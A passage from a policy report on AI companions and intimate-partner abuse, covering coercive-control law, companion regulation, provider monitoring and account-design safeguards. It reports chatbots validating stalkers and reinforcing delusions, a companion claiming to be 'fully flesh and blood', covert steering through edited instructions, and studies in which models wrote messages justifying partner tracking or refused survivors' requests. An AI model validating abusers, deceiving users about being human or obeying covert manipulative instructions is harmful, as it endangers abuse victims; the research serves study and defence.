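The cases may have deterred other vendors, but this is hard to establish. *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* (2025), from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), argues that the SpyFone ban deters companies that might otherwise enter the business, but also reports that stalkerware has become more prevalent since 2021. Both can be true, since the trade might have grown faster without the ban, but nobody has shown that it would have. The number of distinct stalkerware products had fallen slightly by 2025, which could mean that some vendors gave up or that customers had concentrated on the remaining products.

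The FTC could use its powers against some abuses by companion operators. For example, it could treat a false promise of encryption like Seewa AI's as deceptive if a company made it to American customers. But its stalkerware cases depended on a company that sold a monitoring product, and no such company is involved when a man uses his wife's password to read her chats.

### Who can commit coercive control

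Laws against coercive control apply to that man more directly. They differ in who can commit the offence and what prosecutors must prove.

| Place and start date | Who can commit the offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, December 2015 | A current or former partner, or a relative | Repeated or continuous controlling or coercive behaviour that had a serious effect on the victim, and that the offender knew or ought to have known would have one | 5 years |
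| Scotland, April 2019 | A current or former partner | A course of abusive behaviour that a reasonable person would think likely to cause physical or psychological harm, with intent to cause harm or recklessness about it | 14 years |
| New South Wales, July 2024 | An adult who is a current or former intimate partner | Abusive conduct intended to coerce or control, and likely to cause fear of violence or seriously impair daily life | 7 years |
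| Queensland, May 2025 | An adult in a domestic relationship, which includes relatives and unpaid carers | Repeated domestic violence intended to coerce or control, and reasonably likely to cause harm | 14 years |

The English offence, in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, originally applied to relatives and former partners only if they lived with the victim. Parliament removed that condition from April 2023. This matters for companions because a former husband who still has the password can read his ex-wife's chats without living with her. The offence excludes parents and others responsible for a child under 16, so a mother who reads her 14-year-old's companion chats does not commit it, though child-protection laws may apply.

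None of these offences fits a company that runs a companion service. Even if a woman calls her companion her boyfriend, the law does not treat her as the operator's partner. An individual who runs a companion for his girlfriend is her partner, so they could apply to him. If the founder of a small site became fixated on a user he barely knew, prosecutors would have to use stalking or harassment laws, which do not require a relationship.

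Covert surveillance can be hard to prosecute under England's coercive control law, which requires a "serious effect" on the victim. She must have feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected her daily life. A woman who does not know that her husband reads her chats with an AI companion may have experienced neither. Prosecutors could still point to what he did with the information, such as starting an argument whenever she planned to see her sister. If he only read the chats, or secretly changed what the companion said, they might have no case until she found out.

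Under the Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018, prosecutors do not have to prove that the victim suffered harm. The Act lists monitoring a partner's daily activities and isolating her from friends or relatives among the effects that make behaviour abusive, so it comes closest to covering a man who secretly rewrites an AI companion to turn his partner against her sister. New South Wales likewise does not require proof that any fear or impairment occurred, but its prosecutors must prove that the accused intended to coerce or control. That would be harder if he said he was worried about his partner's mental health.

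All these offences concern repeated conduct, so a single look at a partner's phone would not be enough. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes even a single instance of unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but a man who opened the account and pays for it can claim he had permission. Prosecutors also need evidence of who did what, which can be hard to find when a login is shared.

Courts can deal with technological monitoring when there is evidence of it. In the Dublin case described earlier, the husband's cameras were part of the coercive control he admitted. No reported prosecution appears to involve access to a partner's AI companion.

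### Companion laws in California and New York

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. As enacted, both focus on making sure users know they are talking to software and on responding to suicidal thoughts.

New York requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The law requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

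California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a companion is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Operators must publish their protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and from July 2027 must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. For users they know to be minors, they must disclose that the companion is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take measures to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

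Neither law requires an operator to tell a user which people have opened her chats or changed her companion's instructions, and neither prohibits covert steering as such. An earlier version of the California bill required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Those audits would have checked compliance with a law about labels and self-harm, so an auditor might not have needed to check system prompts for steering.

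It is too early to measure the effect of the labels. Brigham and colleagues' December 2025 count of apps with AI notices could serve as a baseline, although it did not test compliance with either state's law. Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, asked several companions in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Nastia answered that it was "fully flesh and blood", while Pi said it was an AI. Her examples show that labels have not become universal, but because she works in Britain, they are not evidence that the American laws have failed.

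State attorneys general have also sued AI companies. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of subjecting children and other residents to an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment", and California made a similar allegation against OpenAI in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, as Phillips reports. Such suits could cover conduct that the companion laws leave out. The allegations are still unproven, and they concern unsafe products more than secret access to an individual's chats.

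The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they develop characters, profit from engagement, and use or share personal information from conversations. These questions address covert steering more directly than the state laws do. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, and they create no new duties towards users. Any findings would protect people only if the FTC, legislators or the companies acted on them.

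### China's rules on humanlike AI services

China's rules, in force since July 2026, address influence more directly by prohibiting services from trying to make users emotionally dependent. The American laws would allow an operator to encourage dependence as long as it met its duties on labels and self-harm.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would also have required providers to protect conversations with measures such as encryption and access controls, let users delete them, and obtain consent before passing them to third parties unless another law allowed it. Large services would have had to assess their own security and report to regulators. These provisions would do more to prevent operators from handling chat logs carelessly or selling them than to stop a partner who has the user's password from reading them.

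The same draft would have let guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of a child's use, block particular characters and limit time on the service. Many parents would use these controls to protect a child, but a controlling parent could use them to cut a child off from a companion they confide in. A summary would at least be less intrusive than the full chat log.

### The European ban on manipulation and the Replika fine

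The EU's AI Act contains the most direct prohibition of covert steering. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold:

- the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour
- it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision
- she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made
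- that decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate provision bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An operator that secretly instructed a companion to turn a lonely user against her family could well meet these conditions. A plea that keeps someone in the chat for another minute probably would not, because the harm is too small. Gradual influence falls between those cases, and an investigator would have to show what the companion did and which decision it changed. The experiments on covert persuasion suggest that this would be difficult even with a control group, which an investigator looking at one user's life would not have.

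The Act also exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties it places on deployers. A husband who edits the instructions of his wife's AI companion is therefore probably outside the ban, even if a company that wrote the same instructions would clearly violate it.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no effective way to check users' ages. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

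The case shows that a regulator can suspend a companion service quickly, although the fine came more than two years after the order. It does not establish that Luka secretly steered anyone or let third parties read chats. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law that Italy enforced, would be useful against an operator that did either, because it requires a lawful basis for processing personal data and appropriate security for it. Like the AI Act, it exempts purely personal activity, so it is of little use against a partner who misuses a companion at home.

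### The gap in the United Kingdom

Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper published on 24 November, examines how people in Britain use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. It does not change the law. Ofcom regulates online services under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for sites where people see one another's posts.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. Many one-to-one companions could meet all three conditions. Ofcom says that any change to its powers is a matter for government and Parliament, and that it is supporting the government as it considers changes.

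The gap follows from how the Act defines user-generated content. Fussell, then Ofcom's interim head of online safety, explained in a letter to companies that other users must be able to encounter such content. A private conversation between one woman and her companion does not qualify. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that group chats or user-made characters can bring a service within the Act. A site where strangers publish companions may therefore have duties that a one-to-one app lacks, even if people confide just as much in both.

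Pornography can also bring a companion within the Act. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that in January Ofcom began investigating whether effective age checks were in place at Novi, whose companion service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom could investigate age checks without finding out who reads adults' chats or what instructions the companion follows.

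Extending the Act to every chatbot would close the gap in its coverage, but its requirements might still be inadequate. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) argues that the Act concentrates on removing content and protecting children, while the greater risk lies in companions designed to make people believe they care. If a companion covertly steered a user by suggesting they not ring their sister tonight, a moderator would have no illegal content to remove. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends that the government's AI Security Institute collect long-term data on companion use and consider age limits for social and romantic companions as well as pornographic ones. Neither measure would reveal whether an abusive partner has access to someone's companion.

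In June 2026, the engineering body IEEE published a recommended practice for AI systems that emulate empathy to build relationships with users. Legislators who want to regulate the relationship itself could draw on this standard. *Intimate Functionality*, published by Tech Policy Press and written by the chair of the group that wrote the standard, presents it as a starting point for regulators. The standard is voluntary, so for now it cannot be used to force an operator to open its logs.

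### What each rule covers

The table compares what the rules require or prohibit. Some entries in the columns on secret access and covert steering are interpretations that courts may not have tested.

| Rule | Secret access by third parties | Covert steering | Audit | AI labels or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC stalkerware orders | Yes, for the companies named | No | Security assessments every two years | No |
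| Coercive control offences | Yes, as part of a partner's abusive pattern; some laws include relatives | Possibly, on the same condition | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | No | No | No; annual reports from 2027 | Both |
| New York's companion law | No | No | No | Both |
| China's rules | Partly: the draft limited sharing by providers | Partly: ban on inducing dependence | The draft required large providers to assess their own security | Both |
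| EU AI Act | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Regulators can investigate | Labels, under a separate duty |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for operators | Only through limits on using personal data | Regulators can audit | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | No | Ofcom can investigate services the Act covers | Self-harm content, on services the Act covers |

Character creators are the hardest to place in these categories. Coercive control offences do not apply to a stranger who writes a companion that urges users to cut off their families, because he is not the users' partner. If he does it as a hobby, the EU's exemption for personal activity may also protect him. The platform that publishes his character has duties under several of these laws, but it could meet its American duties by labelling the character as AI and referring suicidal users to a crisis line.

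A woman whose partner set up her AI companion also has little protection in practice, even where his conduct is a crime. She would need to find out that he had access, preserve evidence of it and persuade the police that it was part of a pattern. The operator may hold the only record of which device opened her chats or changed the character, but none of the companion laws in the table expressly requires it to keep such a record for her.

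## Whether monitoring by providers protects users or exposes them

Operators of AI companions may hold the only evidence that a user's partner is reading the chats or altering the companion, which is one reason for closer monitoring. *Responsible AI for AI companions must actively combat violence toward intimate partners*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives another reason, which is that some users are themselves abusing a partner. The paper argues that companions validate their users so consistently that a man can rehearse violence against his girlfriend without meeting resistance. Existing safety work protects the user, but his girlfriend may never open the app. The paper therefore calls for providers to monitor users' behaviour and enforce their rules in graduated steps. It also calls for survivors to help test these systems, and for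 finer categories of harm that can reveal a pattern of violence across many conversations.

A year earlier, the US National Network to End Domestic Violence had warned that stored chats endanger survivors. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a provider cannot detect a pattern that develops over months without keeping the conversations, or at least notes on them. It cannot keep only the abusers' chats, because it does not know in advance who the abusers are.

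### Abusers who used chatbots

The best example of monitoring that worked is the case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about his break-up with a girlfriend of six months. His messages soon turned to rape and murder, and he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI, which lets a team review chats when its system detects a possible plan to harm someone, reported him to the FBI.

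According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), OpenAI reported a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages in May. Officers then checked on the woman, who described him as jealous and controlling. She had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. Police arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies in a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction. He received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). The woman had saved screenshots of his harassment, but she could not have seen the plans he described to ChatGPT. 凤凰网 notes that such reports by OpenAI are still rare.

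In another case, the chatbot appears to have encouraged a stalker. Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of stalking and threatening women in several states. The indictment described how he relied on a chatbot's advice while stalking them (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

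The news site Court Watch reports from the indictment that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He said it had told him that "haters" were good for his podcast, that he should keep messaging women, and that he might meet his future wife at a gym. Gyms had been banning him for harassing women. Most of this comes from Dadig's own podcast, so his guilty plea is good evidence of the stalking but not of the chatbot's exact words.

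Two lawsuits each allege that ChatGPT reinforced a dangerous man's delusions. In April 2026 a California woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who allegedly used its GPT-4o model to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and psychologically defective. He allegedly sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports her claim that OpenAI received at least three warnings about him. The company's safety system allegedly blocked his account before an employee restored it. In the other suit, described by Fortune (2025), the estate of 83-year-old Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of the son she lived with and helped direct them at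 her before he killed her.

All four men used ChatGPT, not a dedicated companion app, and the cases do not show that any of them would have behaved better without it. If the Californian woman's account is true, detection is not enough, because the system caught the man and a person then restored his access. Zhou was unusually easy to catch because he described a killing in advance. The abuser who gave ChatGPT transcripts of his partner's phone calls for "tone analysis" may never have written anything that resembled a threat. Much coercive control would look equally harmless in any single chat, which is why the position paper recommends detection over long periods.

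### The order to keep deleted chats

The Network's warning followed a copyright case. News publishers suing OpenAI wanted it to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to issue a blanket order, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so by 13 May, when Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output log data that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a district judge declined to reconsider the order in June.

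OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order in The New York Times's lawsuit required it to keep them. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise and Edu. It also covered businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI may therefore have kept the deleted chats of people who used a companion app built on its models, even if they had no ChatGPT account and did not know about the lawsuit.

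NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) warns that survivors' chats could be exposed, misused or used against them in court. The court order covered even Temporary Chat, a mode that survivors might reasonably consider private. Chatbots also fall outside the confidentiality rules that bind lawyers, health-care providers and victims' advocates. Torek points out that federally funded victim services, for example, need a survivor's informed written consent before they share information that identifies her.

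Torek adds that opponents in court often use digital evidence to attack a person's credibility or fitness. In a custody dispute, a husband's lawyer might quote a question his wife asked a chatbot at her lowest point and then deleted. Torek also fears that the separate store of logs might be less secure than ordinary data. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it, which offers some reassurance, although users cannot verify this themselves.

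The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains the publishers supplied. OpenAI may therefore still have a chat that a survivor in Ohio deleted in July 2025, but it no longer has to keep one deleted by a survivor in Leeds.

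The publishers separately obtained an order for 20 million randomly sampled conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI said it would comply while it appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It was first removing names, passwords and other identifying details. The conversations would go to the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants, who have no obvious reason to look for a particular woman. The users in the sample had no say in the disclosure.

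There appears to be no known case of an abuser obtaining a survivor's chats because of either order. The Network warned of what might happen, while Zhou's former girlfriend faced a specific threat. But the preservation order showed that a court can override a company's promise to delete chats. The order did not affect customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing anything, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. Not recording a survivor's chats is therefore the surest protection, but it would also make them useless for detecting a pattern of abuse over months.

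OpenAI proposed a compromise in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), announcing plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems and could pass only serious ones, such as a threat to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. The software would have to send the reviewers those messages in readable form, so everyone else's privacy would depend on how rarely it did so. This design might still catch someone like Zhou, but it would probably miss a man who never made a threat.

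### Telling an abuser from a survivor

A provider that monitors for abuse has to tell apart a man who asks a chatbot how to cut his girlfriend off from her friends and a woman who asks whether her boyfriend is doing this to her. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested this distinction on single requests and short exchanges, but no published test appears to cover months of real conversations.

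Tan and colleagues wrote 110 requests, half as if from people who wanted to manipulate someone and half as if from people who wanted protection from manipulation. The requests ranged from crude emotional pressure to planned financial exploitation. The researchers put them to an AI agent running Llama 3.2, a small model, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the replies. The agent gave harmful help on 69.1% of the attackers' requests and 1.8% of the victims'. Adding a general safety instruction lowered the rate for attackers only to 60%.

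Tan and colleagues then added a policy gate, a program that checks each reply before the user sees it. The judge gives the reply two scores from 0 to 3, one for harmful assistance and one for practical help with a manipulative plan. The gate replaces the reply with a refusal if either score is 2 or more, or if the judge detects a high-risk tactic, such as encouraging someone to rely on one person alone. With the gate in place, the judge found no harmful assistance in any of the 110 replies.

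A figure near zero was almost guaranteed, because the gate blocked replies that the judge had scored as harmful and the same judge then assessed the outcome. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful help, which is better evidence. In the main test, the gate was also applied only to requests already identified as coming from attackers. Tan and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound.

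With the labels removed, the gate blocked replies to 38 of the 55 attackers and one of the 55 victims. That victim had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The agent's reply analysed the manipulation, and the gate treated the analysis as an attempt to manipulate. One error in 55 requests is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 9.6%.

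When abusers are a small minority, even a low error rate can mean that most of the users flagged are not abusers. Suppose a provider used the gate to flag users, which Tan and colleagues do not propose, and 100 of every 10,000 conversations about relationships came from abusers. At the rates in the test, the gate would flag about 69 of those 100 conversations and 180 of the others, including some from survivors. Withholding a single reply from a survivor would usually do little harm, but suspending her account or sending her chats to the police could do a lot. The evidence therefore supports the mildest steps of graduated enforcement much better than the severe ones.

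Human reviewers would not remove the problem, because they also disagree about which replies are harmful. Three people independently labelled 60 of the agent's replies, and on average any two of them agreed 81% of the time about whether a reply gave harmful help. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.49 for harmful help and 0.90 for whether the agent had refused.

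The benchmark also has no category for an abuser who presents himself as the victim. For example, a man might write that his girlfriend is manipulating him and ask how to check where she goes. The ex-boyfriend in the California lawsuit allegedly portrayed the woman as the abuser, so a system that relied on his account might have offered him support.

### How models respond to partner control

Models may also treat abuse as less serious when the victim is a partner. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) asked six AI systems to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a woman or sharing intimate images of her. Each system received 1,600 requests in December 2025. The requests varied by relationship, type of abuse, whether the woman had ever consented and how strongly she had objected.

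Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. A warning followed by the message counted as a failure to refuse. ChatGPT failed to refuse 19.1% of requests about a long-term partner, 15.3% about a spouse or live-in partner and 3.4% about a stranger. Claude failed to refuse 9.25% of requests about tracking and monitoring, and less than 2% for each other type of abuse.

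To isolate the effect of the relationship, Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the victim, who was "my wife" or another partner in one version and "a stranger" or an acquaintance in the other. ChatGPT failed to refuse 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. Most of the pairs were based on kinds of request that had already produced failures, so the ratios do not describe ordinary use. Still, a monitoring system built from similar models might overlook partner surveillance in particular.

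All six systems refused almost every request when a short preamble stated that the request would be assessed under the EU directive on violence against women. A provider could add this preamble to every conversation without storing any chats, which makes it attractive to both sides of the dispute. But Lyu and colleagues tested it only on abusers' requests, and it might also lead a model to refuse survivors' requests.

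In June 2026, the same three researchers examined the survivor's side, using the scenario of the woman who turns on location sharing for her boyfriend and asks for help writing an apology. Chang and colleagues translated the scenario into nine languages, varied the boyfriend's reason and his distress, and collected 3,528 replies from seven models. In every language, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the apology. The other five models were much less consistent.

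| Language | Declined, all seven models | Declined, the five inconsistent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 83% | 76% |
| English | 79% | 70% |
| Catalan | 72% | 61% |
| Russian | 68% | 55% |
| French | 66% | 52% |
| Arabic | 64% | 50% |
| Spanish | 62% | 47% |
| Hindi | 54% | 36% |
| Chinese | 43% | 20% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese. In Hindi, the five inconsistent models described the tracking as control in 83% of replies when the boyfriend said he wanted to protect her, but in 40% when he said an ex had cheated on him. A provider that tested its monitoring only in English could therefore greatly overestimate how well it protects people who use other languages.

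Declining to write the letter is not always the safest response. A frightened woman may want to calm her boyfriend tonight and leave next week, and the specialists who run security clinics for survivors leave such choices to the client. Chang and colleagues, who did not formally consult survivors, counted outright refusal as the best outcome. They also scored whether a reply identified the boyfriend's behavior as controlling, challenged the woman's self-blame and affirmed her right to decide. A model could do all three while helping her with the wording.

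### Parental controls, activity summaries and emergency contacts

Some products report on a user to someone she knows. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent could set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory, but could not read the chats. If OpenAI's systems and reviewers found signs of serious risk, such as self-harm, the parent could receive an alert. The teenager could unlink the accounts, but OpenAI would notify the parent.

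Character.AI's Parental Insights, introduced in March 2025, sent parents a weekly email showing how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters, but not the conversations themselves. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering an option for ChatGPT to contact someone the user had chosen if the user was in a severe crisis.

A controlling partner could still learn something from such reports. A summary might show that a woman had begun talking to a character called "Divorce Coach" or that she was awake at three every morning.

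People came to use parental-control apps on their partners because the software works the same way on a wife's phone as on a child's. Vendors had little reason to check whose phone it was. By labeling their apps as parental controls, stalkerware vendors such as Retina-X gave the apps a respectable purpose without limiting them to it.

The same thing could happen with companions, although there appear to be no reports of it yet. A man who sets up an account for his girlfriend could enter a birth date that makes her 15 and link himself as her parent. An emergency contact could also become dangerous without any deception. A woman might name her husband as her contact while the marriage was good and then forget she had. If she later told her companion that she could not go on living with him, the alert might go to him.

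Several safeguards would make such features harder to turn on an adult:

- **Proof of age:** The service should require more than a birth date typed by the account administrator before it allows supervision, and should end supervision when the user turns 18.
- **A safe way out:** An adult whom the service has wrongly treated as a child should be able to correct this without the supposed parent's approval. The service should check her age before it tells him that she has unlinked the accounts.
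- **Little detail:** An alert should say only that the person may need help, and leave out quotations, topics, character names and location.
- **A choice at the time:** Before contacting anyone, the app should show the user whom it would alert, ask whether that is safe, and offer a crisis line or another person instead.
- **Quiet changes:** The user should be able to replace an emergency contact without the service telling the previous one.

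Someone in a crisis may not answer when the service asks whether it is safe to alert a relative. The service could then pass the case to a trained crisis worker before alerting anyone in the family. That would also help a 15-year-old whose father is both her legal guardian and the person hurting her, whom proof of age cannot protect. However, a partner who has the user's password can name himself as the emergency contact and answer the safety question for her.

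## Which design changes limit a hostile account holder

AI companion designers could limit what a partner can do with a shared login by changing how the companion's accounts, records and settings work.

The table rates the main options. "Tested" means researchers have examined the measure in other products. None of the tests described below involved an AI companion. "Plausible" means the measure fits what researchers know about abusers and how companion services usually work. "Untested" means the measure has only loose parallels elsewhere.

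| Design change | Whom it mainly limits | Rating for companions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logins for payer and user | A partner or relative who pays | Plausible |
| Access history | A partner who signs in on his own device | Tested on websites, where most histories were unreliable |
| Permanent edit history | Anyone who rewrites the character or memory | Untested |
| Quick removal of other people's access | A former partner who can still sign in | Plausible |
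| Short retention and full deletion | Anyone who gains access later | Plausible |
| Encryption with a key only the user holds | The operator, a buyer of the archive or a hacker | Plausible |
| Limits on remote changes | A partner or character creator | Untested |
| Quick exit | Someone who glances at the screen | Tested on websites, with mixed results |
| Private export of data | A partner who would punish her for leaving | Untested |

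### Separate logins for payer and user

With separate logins, the payer's account would hold only the card details, receipts and renewal date. The person who talks to the companion would have her own password and recovery address, and only her login would open the chats, memory and character settings. Many family subscriptions already work roughly like this. The service could also send security notices to her address, which it cannot do if its records list only one customer.

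This would reverse a common default. Bellini (2024) notes in *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* that products still give whoever installs them or creates the account an "outsized role" compared with secondary users, even though research has shown that abusers exploit this.

The payer could still threaten to cancel the subscription. The service could weaken that threat by giving the user a few weeks to take over the payments before it deletes anything. Receipts should not reveal how often she uses the companion.

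A controlling man can stand beside his partner while she chooses a password, or demand it later. Separate logins would therefore give her the most protection from a partner who would look through her account if it were easy but would not force her to give him the password, and from a former partner who has moved out. Once he has left, she could change her password without needing a code sent to his email.

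Limits on account holders can also hinder carers. A daughter who manages an AI companion for her father with dementia may need to block purchases or fix settings. The service could offer a limited carer role that lets her do this without reading his chats, and show him in plain words what she can do.

### What access histories reveal

Many websites let users see recent logins or a list of signed-in devices. In *Account Security Interfaces*, Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) studied how survivors use these screens, drawing on 28 transcripts of consultations with 22 survivors at a New York clinic. One client took a screenshot whenever her husband's connection appeared, to use as evidence in their divorce. Another went through Google's Security Checkup, which reviews an account's protections, and found her husband's phone number listed for account recovery. A third had not thought to check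 which devices were signed in, and learned only afterwards that her abuser had been reading her Facebook messages.

The screens also confused people, including the consultants. One client worried about a phone that had been switched off in a cabinet for a long time. Another saw what looked like a second Mac, which may have been the same computer with a different browser. The researchers selected transcripts in which people discussed these screens, so the study cannot show how often the screens help.

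*Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, by Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, reports the largest test so far, covering 100 popular websites between May 2024 and July 2025. The researchers logged in to each account from a "victim's" device and an "attacker's" device, then checked what the victim could see. Twenty-nine sites offered no history or notification. For the other 71, the table shows the most useful detail available, first accepting every detail as displayed and then counting only those that the attacker's device could not disguise.

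| Most useful detail about a login | Sites, at face value | Sites, counting only reliable details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Date or time | 4 | 45 |
| Location | 4 | 1 |
| Type of browser or operating system | 17 | 3 |
| Software version or device model | 38 | 14 |
| Permanent identifier, such as a serial number | 2 | 2 |

On 41 of the 61 sites that showed a location or device, an attacker could therefore leave the victim with no reliable information except the time, which helps only if she is sure she was not using the account then. Some histories listed only active sessions, so an attacker could disappear from them by logging out. Thirty-four of the 71 sites sent no notifications, so users had to check for intrusions themselves.

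The survey covered only websites, and it measured what an attacker could do rather than what abusive partners usually do. Many abusive partners rely on a service's ordinary screens and may never disguise a device. Even so, a companion service that copied a typical login history would give its users weak protection.

Better access histories are technically possible. Websites normally cannot read a device's serial number, because that would also let them track people. *Encrypted Access Logging for Online Accounts* (Ortega Pérez, Daffalla and Ristenpart, 2025) describes this as a conflict between accurate device identification and privacy. Its proof of concept avoids the conflict by encrypting device details in the log, but it needs operating system makers to cooperate with online services. *Trace* (Gerhart, Ortega Pérez and Ristenpart, 2026) says that this design could miss some entries and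 proposes one that records every access.

Alerting users to every login is simpler, but *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that this contributes to warning fatigue. The paper also argues that users should not be solely responsible for spotting malicious logins.

### A history of edits that nobody can erase

A companion also needs a record of changes to its character and memory. Suppose someone adds the line "her sister is jealous of her". The service would save the old and new text, the time and the device, and nobody could delete the entry from either login for, say, a year. The user could then restore the earlier version with one tap. As with access logs, an outside organisation would need to hold a copy of the record, or a digital fingerprint of it that would reveal any alteration by the operator.

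A change history would not help if the hostile account holder made the change on the victim's phone, because he could claim that she made it herself and forgot.

The history could itself be used for monitoring, since a man who can open it would learn when his partner uses the companion and whether she has bought a new phone. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest alerting users when someone opens a log, which would help a woman whose partner is reading her log. But on a shared account, the same alert could tell him that she has begun checking the log. Separate logins would avoid this because the alert would go only to her.

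### Quick removal of another person's access

Changing a password may not remove an intruder. The intruder may still be signed in on an old tablet, control the recovery number or have registered their own passkey, a way of signing in without a password. A companion service could list signed-in devices, recovery numbers, passkeys, carers and emergency contacts on one screen, and let the user remove them individually or all at once.

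If either person on a shared login can remove the other, the abuser can lock the victim out first, so the removal button must not work equally well for both. With separate logins, the service could let the victim remove anyone from her chats and let the payer control only the payments. For accounts that already share a login, the service would have to decide who the companion belongs to, and neither the payment card nor the registered email address is good evidence of that.

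Removing someone's access quickly can also be dangerous. Daffalla and colleagues describe a consultation in which a client signed out an unfamiliar device before the consultant explained that some abusers become more aggressive after losing access. They also found that survivors often hesitated to change settings because they were unsure what would happen. The screen for removing access could therefore explain what the other person will notice and let the user schedule the change for a day when she expects to be somewhere safe.

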